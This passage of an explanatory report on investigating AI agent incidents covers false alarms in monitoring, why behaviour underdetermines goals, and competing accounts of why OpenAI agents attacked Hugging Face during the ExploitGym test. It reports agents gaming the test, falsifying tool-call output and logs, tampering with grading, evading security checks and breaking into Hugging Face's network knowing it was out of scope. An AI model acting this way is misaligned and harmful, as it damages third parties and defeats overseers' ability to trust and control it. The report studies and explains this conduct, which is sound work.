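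Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they had six days at OpenAI. When time is that short, it helps to have known answers to check the AI's work against. AI agents also did much of the work on the reconstructed timestamps, and the investigators could measure those errors because they had thousands of known times for comparison. They had no known answers for whether a summary was too favorable to an agent. An investigator can create some known answers by planting cases among the transcripts and counting how many the AI finds. People also need to read a random sample of the runs that the AI passed as harmless, because checking only the runs it flagged won't reveal what it missed.

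### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose an agent did something seriously wrong in 10 of 10,000 runs, and a detector catches 95% of those runs but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
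| Harmless runs | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All runs | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms are real, so a flagged agent has about a 9% chance of being guilty. Reading "95% accurate" as a 95% chance of guilt would greatly overstate it.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the behaviour is. If 700 of the 10,000 runs were real cases, about the proportion of transcripts with falsified entries, the same detector would raise 665 true alarms and 93 false ones, so 88% would be real. With only 10 real cases, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to 49%. Catching every real case instead of 95% of them would barely change that share.

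A second check on the flagged runs helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. With the same error rates, such a check would keep about nine of the real cases and one of the false ones, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be real. Running the same model on the same transcript again would help much less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes. Comparing the flagged run with a firewall log would be a better test.

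OpenAI reports that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is evidence about the detection rate from a case OpenAI already understood. It doesn't show how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged. The false-alarm rate matters because OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If all the false alarms in the example were severe, checking them could take up to 50 hours of staff time per 10,000 runs.

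An investigator reviewing old records can tolerate far more false alarms than someone on call at night. Anthropic's wider search of its old transcripts flagged millions of them and found four incidents.

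## Why the same actions can fit several goals

An investigator who correctly reads complete and genuine records of a run knows what the agent did, but still has to work out what it was trying to achieve. This is hard because of underdetermination, which means that the same evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. Some of the difficulty is practical, but some is mathematical, and better logging cannot remove the mathematical part.

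### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals

People usually explain behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, asks which beliefs and goals would make sense of its behaviour so far, and uses them to predict what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not bears hold that belief.

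Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the same approach to language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. Programmers routinely attribute beliefs to models in this way. For example, a programmer who decides that a model "thinks" the project uses a different packaging tool will correct the prompt, and the correction often works.

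Smith and colleagues write that knowing any two of an agent's desires, beliefs and actions helps to predict the third. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or escape, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs. A model's beliefs also shift with its prompt more than an animal's shift with its surroundings, and the model may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role.

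An action is evidence of a goal only when combined with assumptions about what the agent believed and how competent it was. For example, an agent might send a file of passwords to an outside address. If it believed the address was the company's backup server, it was trying to do its job. If it knew the address belonged to a stranger, the same action looks like theft. If it attached the wrong file by mistake, the action is weak evidence of its goal.

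An agent's actions depend on its competence as well as its goal, even in simple tasks. In Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments, the agent's share of optimal moves fell steadily as the mazes became larger and more obstructed, although its task stayed the same. An observer who ignored the difficulty of the mazes might conclude that the agent cared less about the target in the larger ones.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

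Researchers have studied a precise version of this problem for over 25 years. In reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward, which assigns a number to each situation, and a program learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell set out the mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal.

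The standard model has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy assigns an action to every state. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward R explains a policy π. It does so exactly when, for every action a,

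(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a contains those for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent that follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires that switching to action a for one step never leads to a higher expected long-run value than following the policy.

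If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy. The same is true of any constant reward, because an agent that earns the same amount whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action to another. Complete indifference therefore fits every possible log. It is an implausible explanation of a busy agent's behaviour, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the log.

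A less obvious ambiguity comes from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. The optimal behaviour does not change. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with each step discounted:

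[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), and the later terms cancel in the same way. If the path goes on indefinitely and Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in a server room and 0 elsewhere. The agent earns 9 points for entering the room, loses 1 for every further step it stays there, and loses 10 on leaving. If it enters and leaves on the next step, the discounted total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it stays forever, the discounted losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and the total is again 0. The agent's best course of action is the same as it would be without this reward, although someone who read the reward might think the agent wanted to be in server rooms.

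This ambiguity is mostly harmless for prediction, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment also lead to the same damage. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding a term of any other form to the reward can change the best behaviour in some environment. Many more rewards are equivalent within a single task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best behaviour in that task. Some of those rewards would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. For example, in a sandbox where agents can't reach their logs, an agent that would delete them looks the same as one that wouldn't.

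### Goals and competence together

All of this assumes that the agent chooses the best action for its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and irrationality. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

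For any policy and any reward, some planner (a way of turning rewards into behavior) produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can be defined to produce the same policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three odd planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. In the first, the agent is indifferent to everything and happens to behave this way. In the second, it wants to take exactly the actions it takes, for their own sake. In the third, it wants to avoid exactly those actions, but its planner always picks the worst available option. On this third reading, an agent that weakens a test might want honest testing but consistently choose actions that undermine it.

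Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify the goal. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and the three odd pairs are among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible pair also gives another pair that fits the same actions. The two minus signs add very little code, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite.

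The result depends on the programming language used for the measurement, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic accounts of human behaviour are more complex than the odd pairs. One argument is that a realistic account would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The result about mirror images does not depend on this conjecture, and is troubling even if the conjecture is false.

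Longer observation would not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the entire policy. The observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call "normative assumptions". They think people share these assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about one another's motives.

Investigators can test an AI agent's competence separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates an agent's capabilities in controlled settings, then compares the best it could do on a task with what it actually does. If the agent can write a correct fix but weakens the test instead, inability is a poor explanation. However, capability tests also rely on behaviour, so they measure ability only if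 the agent is trying. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails for an agent that underperforms on purpose.

### Letting the observer choose the environment

Amin and Singh get more encouraging results by letting the observer change the environment and watch again. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y whenever doing so adds no steps. The observer can tell these explanations apart by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

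If the observer can build any environment, Amin and Singh's two-stage method can recover the whole reward from a few experiments.

1. **Find the best and worst states.** The observer gives the agent a straight choice between pairs of states. Many pairs fit into one experiment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.
2. **Place every other state on the scale between them.** In each remaining state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer adjusts α until the agent is indifferent.

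The agent is indifferent when R(s) = αR_min + (1 − α)R_max. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7, if R_min is 0 and R_max is 1. Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty for all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 experiments would be enough.

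The assumptions are strong. The agent must choose optimally in every environment and have the same reward in all of them, and that reward must not be constant across states. Rewards must also attach to states rather than to moves between them, which rules out additions like the server-room bonus. The observer must also see the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches. Amin and Singh call the observer's unlimited control over the environment unrealistic.

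They also tested a less powerful observer, who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With observations from a single maze, the estimated reward was typically off by more than 5 points for at least one square, even in the best of the many mazes they tried. Combining observations from several well-chosen mazes was effective for identifying the reward.

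Arghal and colleagues doubt that the assumptions behind the full result hold for agents built on language models. Changing the environment usually means changing the prompt, and a new prompt may give the agent a different goal. These agents also make many mistakes. Testing an agent in more mazes would never resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because an agent that wants to avoid x and always chooses badly takes the same routes as one that wants to reach x and chooses well. Observers can therefore distinguish goals by varying the conditions only if they first assume some level of competence. Varying the conditions is still a better use of time than watching the same task for longer.

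### Predicting an agent in a new setting

An observer who knows an agent's goal and trusts its competence may still be unable to predict its next move, because that move also depends on the agent's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues work out how much uncertainty remains, assuming that the agent maximises a utility (a measure of how good an outcome is) that observers can see in the data. They also assume that the agent's internal model of the world correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where people have watched it.

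In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and observers know how patients do under each. Blood pressure, which takes one of two levels, also matters. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of those levels. Patients who reach that level through a drug may differ from those who have it naturally, so the old data don't settle what will happen. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on all the old data:

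| World model | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds | The system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Nothing in the system's past behaviour reveals which of the two models it has learned.

With two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, the smallest advantage that the system could see in treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

P₁(z, success) + P₀(z, failure) − 1,

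where z is the new blood-pressure level and P₁ and P₀ are the observed probabilities under each treatment. Here this gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The corresponding figure for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is −0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if one of these figures is above zero.

The formula also implies that, in cases like this one, an observer can prove what the agent will do in a new setting only if that setting closely resembles most of what the observer has already seen. In the old data, 40% of patients had blood pressure z under either treatment, so neither probability could exceed 0.4 and their sum could not reach 1. No pattern of results could have made the system predictable unless more than half of the old patients had blood pressure z.

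Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know only that certain conditions will change, but not how, past behaviour can't rule out any action. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. Allowing for small errors in its world model loosens them, from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88 in one calculation. If the agent is pursuing a hidden goal with no known relation to the one observers measure, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the data are useless for setting them.

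They call an agent's decisions fair from the agent's perspective if its world model predicts that a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group. They show that any behaviour is compatible with perfect fairness in this sense, so an observer can never prove from behaviour alone that the agent intended to be unfair.

These bounds are worst-case because they allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange. A real agent's model is probably less strange than the extremes. Bellot and colleagues show that even modest assumptions about cause and effect narrow the bounds. Their bounds concern what an observer can prove, but an investigator will often have to settle for what is likely.

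### How well classifiers recover goals in practice

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) measured what a statistical classifier can recover about agents whose motivations and moral outlooks are already known. They instructed agents running on Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to explore a text-based dungeon. Each agent had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". Starace and Soule call these outlooks belief systems, though they are closer to values than to factual beliefs. After filtering, the data contained 10,338 games and about 1.2 million steps.

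| Classifiers applied to | Motivation correct (chance 25%) | Moral outlook correct (chance 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model they learned from | 98–100% | 24% or 34%, depending on the type of classifier |
| Three other models | 59–64% | 11–22% |

The columns differ because some goals are easier to infer from actions than others. An agent that wants wealth keeps picking up treasure, but an agent that helps a stranger looks the same whether it acts out of kindness, because a rule requires it, or to keep a balance between two sides. The classifiers did better with evil outlooks (43% on average) than with good ones (30.5%), because betrayal has fewer innocent explanations than help does. More data of the same kind made little difference. When Starace and Soule raised the share of squares with a moral choice from 30% to 81% and let the classifiers read questions the agents had asked, one type of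 classifier improved from 19.2% to 23.0%.

The near-perfect figure for motivations comes from favourable conditions. The classifiers chose from a list of four motivations, and Starace and Soule had designed the treasures to distinguish them. They also kept only games in which the agent had behaved consistently with its assigned profile. Someone investigating an incident has no such list, and the agent's true goal may be one that nobody has considered.

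The classifiers did worse on other models, but Starace and Soule had not retrained them. The lower figures therefore measure how well the learned patterns transfer, and do not show that the other models' motives are harder to read. On one larger model, the moral classifier answered "lawful good" for 99% of games. Starace and Soule conclude that watching behaviour "effectively constrains agent goals", but their figures support this only for a model the classifiers were trained on and a short list of possible goals.

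### Is goal-directedness measurable?

Some researchers have tried to turn the intentional stance into a measurement. Rajcic and Søgaard quote a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this outcome" predicts the decision well. For the goal of reaching the cheese, a mouse that heads straight for it at every turn scores much higher than one that wanders at random. Observers can score each candidate goal this way without looking inside the mouse.

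Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such score can be objective. Some of their objections concern odd cases. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering is as good a strategy as any other, so the measure can't separate a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a capability-adjusted measure like that of Everitt and colleagues could deal with some of these cases. The competing mice are a more serious problem for agents that work in groups.

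Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is more fundamental. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. If one goal consists of conditions p₁ to pₙ and another adds pₙ₊₁, behaviour that satisfies both can't show which goal the mouse has. Someone has to decide how finely to describe the goals before measuring anything. They conclude that the score describes how well a model fits a system, and is not a property of the system alone.

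Looking inside the system does not clearly solve this problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given their raw weights identified the task no better than chance. This was a hard test, since networks can do the same job with very different weights. Arghal and colleagues examined a language model's internal activity as it navigated a maze. They could decode a rough map of the maze, including the target's location, and found the agent's moves broadly consistent with that map. But decoding the target's location does not establish why the agent goes there. External monitors also usually have no access to this internal activity.

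A good reply to Rajcic and Søgaard, which they partly accept, is that predicting an agent may not require a unique goal. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about a man who says he left his keycard at home. He may believe it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which of these he believes. Whichever belief we attribute to him, we can predict that he can't open the office door. Similarly, "wants this cheese" and "wants any cheese" predict the same route through a maze with one piece of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state their assumptions.

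An investigator doesn't need to identify an agent's exact goal if every goal that fits the records would lead to the same behaviour in the situations that matter. An agent that wants cheese and an agent that wants anything yellow behave alike in a maze that contains only yellow cheese, but differently once a lemon is added. The investigator therefore needs to ask in which situations the possible goals would lead to different behaviour, and whether the agent is likely to encounter those situations. The choice of remedy can also depend on which goal the agent has, even when the possible goals would lead to the same next few actions.

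### The rewritten test file in numbers

Probability offers a way to work with several explanations at once. In the invented log described earlier, an agent edited a test file, ran the tests, got a result that indicated no failures, and put the original file back. Suppose there are only two explanations. Either the agent wanted a pass at any cost, or it believed the test was wrong and wanted to correct it. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new piece of evidence on the odds:

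new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the agent wanted a pass) / (probability of the evidence if it wanted a corrected test).

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Before looking at the log, the investigator puts the odds at 1 to 4 that the agent's goal was to get a pass by any means.

| Evidence | Probability if it wanted a pass | Probability if it wanted a corrected test | New odds | Chance that it wanted a pass |
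|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| It edits the test | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 | 23% |
| It restores the file afterwards | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 | 82% |

The edit barely changes the odds, even though it looks suspicious, because both kinds of agent would often edit the file. Restoring the file changes the odds a great deal. An agent that had corrected a faulty test would almost always keep the correction, while an agent that only wanted a pass might restore the file to hide the edit. In the table, that probability is only 0.3, because the tests may fail again if someone reruns them.

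The 82% figure holds only if the records are genuine, the investigator linked both actions to the agent correctly, and the probabilities in the last row apply to agents that have already edited the test and seen the result. The investigator must also count each piece of evidence only once. The `git restore` command and the matching hash both record the same restoration, so an investigator who multiplied by 15 for each would wrongly arrive at 99%.

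The answer is also sensitive to numbers that are hard to estimate. If agents that want a corrected test restore the file 10% of the time instead of 2%, perhaps because they habitually tidy up before finishing, the chance that this agent wanted a pass falls from 82% to 47%. Starting from odds of 1 to 20 instead of 1 to 4 also gives 47%. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, the probabilities of restoring the file describe what an agent with a given goal would do, and they can't be determined from the log.

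The riskiest assumption is that there are only two explanations. As in the earlier discussion of the log, the edit might have been a temporary experiment to locate the fault. Suppose this is as likely at the outset as wanting a pass at any cost, so that the starting odds for a pass, a correction and an experiment are 1 to 4 to 1. Suppose also that an experimenting agent edits the test with probability 0.5 and restores it with probability 0.9. Multiplying the three numbers for each explanation gives:

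- Pass at any cost: 1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 27% of the total.
- Corrected test: 4 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04, or 6%.
- Experiment: 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 67%.

The chance that the agent wanted a pass by any means has dropped from 82% to 27%, although the log is the same. The restoration was strong evidence that the agent was not trying to correct the test. It looked like strong evidence of cheating only because cheating was the one alternative considered.

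Even saying that the agent "wanted a pass" may credit it with too much of a plan. Smith and colleagues note that training can reward a model for changing tests so that they pass, and they think this behaviour is probably closer to a learned reflex than a strategy. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to playing in the garden. The dog can do this without any idea of what its owner believes. An agent with such a habit would edit the test as readily as a scheming agent would, but it would have no particular reason to hide the edit.

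An investigator could replace some of these guesses with counts by giving many copies of the agent a known aim and recording how often they restore the file. The copies should run on the same model as the original agent, because in Starace and Soule's experiment, patterns that identified motives almost perfectly in one model were wrong more than a third of the time in others.

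## Three accounts of motive in the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face raised the same question of motive as the rewritten test file, this time about real agents. Three investigators all described the agents as cheating on ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, but disagreed about what the agents hoped to find on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents wanted solutions to the test. METR, whose team included the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the test was scored.

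| Investigator | Records of actions | Agents' reasoning | What the agents wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs, and agent logs from an outside machine | None reported | Test solutions |
| OpenAI | Internal system records, the message board and transcripts | Chains of thought | Test solutions |
| METR | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | Chains of thought in those transcripts | Mainly information about the scorer |

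### What Hugging Face inferred from its logs

Hugging Face gave no motive in its first disclosure, although it had already analysed its logs of the attack. It offered one on 27 July, in a technical timeline published six days after OpenAI identified the agents as its own. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary, in which Hugging Face inferred that the agent expected to find ExploitGym's models, datasets and reference solutions on the platform. The company believed the whole intrusion was, "from the agent’s point of view, an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

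The main evidence was what the agents took. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets. An early version of the timeline, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, said these contained the solutions to ExploitGym and to CyberGym, a similar test that shares many of ExploitGym's tasks. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company softened this claim on 30 July. It now says only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the tests, and does not claim that every file was a verified answer key.

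The choice of datasets is good evidence that the agents were interested in these tests. An intruder who wanted to sell data or do damage would have had little reason to pick five datasets about hacking tests from everything on the platform. But these datasets might contain solutions, recordings of earlier attempts, or clues to how those attempts were scored, and the download record does not show which of these the agents wanted.

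Other parts of the intrusion are harder to explain as attempts to steal answers. The agents collected credentials and read an internal database, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that they reached 181 devices on the company's private network. They may have needed some of this access to reach private datasets. METR's transcripts suggest that they were also looking for a way to make their tasks easier. PHASEONE, an agent that sent other agents hundreds of assignments, hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure might also be running the programs that ExploitGym asks agents to attack, which would have let the agents swap their targets for easier ones. It therefore sent agents to look for shared machines. In Hugging Face's logs, their search would have looked like any intruder's exploration of a network.

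Hugging Face also wrote of "the agent" as if it had a single point of view. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Because they could have had different reasons, Hugging Face could not establish one motive for the entire intrusion from its logs.

Fortune (2026) presented the timeline as proof of OpenAI's earlier statement that the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". This overstates how independent the two accounts were. Hugging Face learned from OpenAI, not from its own logs, that the intruders had been taking a test, although the logs were consistent with that explanation.

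### OpenAI's account of cheating

OpenAI could read the agents' chains of thought and compare their behaviour in the test with the models' behaviour in training. In its technical report, OpenAI states that the agents were not trying to do the task as intended and "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers meant.

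The training records make it plausible that the agents at Hugging Face were looking for answers. One training task asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent got access to the original program, copied it and earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of the cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files.

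However, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no model has ever solved, though such tasks make up only about 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898). METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym that 30–40% of the targets are unintentionally impossible to break into using the vulnerability the task specifies. Many agents were already very confident that their own task was impossible. They had little reason to steal a legitimate solution if they thought none existed.

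OpenAI's report also contains evidence of another aim. It describes models altering their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator, and agents trying to replace a test target with a program they controlled. Either method could have helped an agent pass without using anyone else's solution. OpenAI does not use either to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The false belief about the scorer

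To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. METR found that within hours of starting the main message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. One agent checked the method against the real flag from its own target, and the flags matched. Agents could therefore produce the correct flag for any task about two days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began, so they did not need to break into another company to get the flags.

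The agents kept looking for a way to pass because they expected a flag obtained this way to fail. They had been instructed to use one particular vulnerability and told that other approaches would fail. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they also believed a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Agents that had already seen their flag through another approach called themselves "poisoned". They thought the scorer would find the flag's first appearance in the transcript and disqualify them.

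This belief was reasonable but wrong. METR believes that OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out. Much of what they did makes sense only given their mistaken belief.

| What agents did | A natural reading without the belief | Reading with the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for other ways to pass when they could already produce correct flags | They did not care about passing | They expected a correct flag alone to fail |
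| Warned newcomers not to look at their flags | They wanted to keep the answers from rivals | They wanted to save newcomers from disqualification |
| Tested ways to falsify tool-call output | They were hiding their actions from people | They wanted to make a flag look legitimately captured |

An investigator could hardly have learned of this belief from Hugging Face's logs, because it concerned a scorer at another company. Besides the agents' instructions, the investigator needed to know what the agents had read and concluded, and how OpenAI was actually scoring them.

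The agents' actions, as well as their words, support METR's explanation. Some agents prepared scripts that would send a message to the board when the scorer checked their flag. A faulty script could have spoiled the agent's own result, and the agent would no longer be running when the message arrived. Early on 11 July, one such message contained the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An agent seeking only a solution would have had little reason to risk its own run to learn how the scorer worked. METR believes that most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the Hugging Face attack went into replacing targets, tampering with transcripts and logs, and tampering with the grading itself.

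### What 100 agents wrote as they joined

METR's figures on motive come mainly from the agents' chains of thought. There is some reason to think these were candid, because the agents worked hard to falsify their tool calls but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests, but is not sure, that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about their reasoning being read, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Even candid reasoning can leave out what determined a choice.

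METR had AI agents analyse the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July, and tag every motive that each of the 100 expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
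| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent had between three and four tags. At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. The tags therefore do little to separate METR's account from the other two. A second step, in which the AI chose a primary motive for each agent, separates them more clearly. It chose understanding the scorer or getting its source code for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30%.

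METR did not have time to inspect the labels carefully or improve the method, and it warns that there may be errors. It also found the two main motives hard to tell apart. An agent might want a record of someone else's run to copy a solution or to see how the scorer worked. The second category includes both, so some of the 30% may have been interested in the scorer. The AI could also have labeled agents as interested in the scorer when they wanted to copy a solution. Its tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about probably matters less here, because neither motive is much more flattering than the other.

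The 100 agents joined after the attack had started, and those that started it may have had different reasons. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when the agent that had founded the board found a restricted dataset of another model's CyberGym runs, which it thought might contain useful information. JAN183411, the agent that later got the first commands running on Hugging Face's servers, hoped to retrieve "prior agents’ hidden logs for exact task". That fits an interest in solutions at least as well as an interest in the scorer. METR adds that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something worth sharing.

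The evidence for widespread interest in the scorer is good, but the 60–30 split is a rough estimate. Some of the disagreement with OpenAI may also come from the ambiguity of the word "solution". The agents already had a way to produce flags, but a stolen method that used the intended vulnerability could still have satisfied the scorer they imagined. For an agent with a solvable task, finding a solution could also be the way to satisfy the scorer.

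The difference matters more when choosing a remedy. Keeping solutions private would remove much of the temptation for agents that wanted answers, but it would do little about agents that believed no legitimate answer existed and wanted to deceive the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would probably help more with those agents.

Neither motive fully explains why agents helped one another to their own detriment. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early for an experiment, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." It believed it was poisoned and so had little to lose. But other agents helped when they expected no benefit, and one described its script for reporting on the scorer as altruistic. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI thinks the collaboration grew out of training in which models worked together through an official tool.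 If that is right, some agents may have joined the attack largely because others already had.

### Whether the agents knew it was out of scope

The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is clearer than the evidence about why they did it. METR ran classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that their own or other agents' actions were unintended. It found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue, citing "task impossible, peers doing it".

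In July, before this evidence was public, Fortune reported that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and might not have considered its work cheating. The transcripts contradict this. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". That claim is about the agent's purpose, and it may well be right. An agent can know that it is breaking into a company's servers without wanting to damage them.

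A few agents acted on their doubts. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen Hugging Face credentials but chose not to delete or restart the company's machines. A third found email credentials on the outside machine and asked the board whether to email a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the third agent apparently complied. Such restraint was rare, but it shows that some agents could recognise a limit and keep to it.

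The sample was small, and METR drew it early in the investigation, when it had only transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. The sample supports the statement that agents often knew they had no permission, but not an estimate of how many of the 700 knew. This knowledge also doesn't help decide between the accounts of motive, because an agent looking for solutions and an agent studying the scorer could both have had it.

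Agents also wrote about avoiding detection, mostly by automated systems. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past security checks, typically ones that blocked their next step. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak, and OpenAI also reports little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Some agents did deceive people when it was useful, for example by giving malicious code changes innocent-looking descriptions, and METR says its scans could have missed more serious cases. On this evidence, deceiving people was not a major purpose of the attack.

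### The terms of METR's investigation

METR's account of motive is the best supported of the three, but OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine. On 29 July the two organisations agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the test. OpenAI had asked for the question about the test and had chosen the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July.

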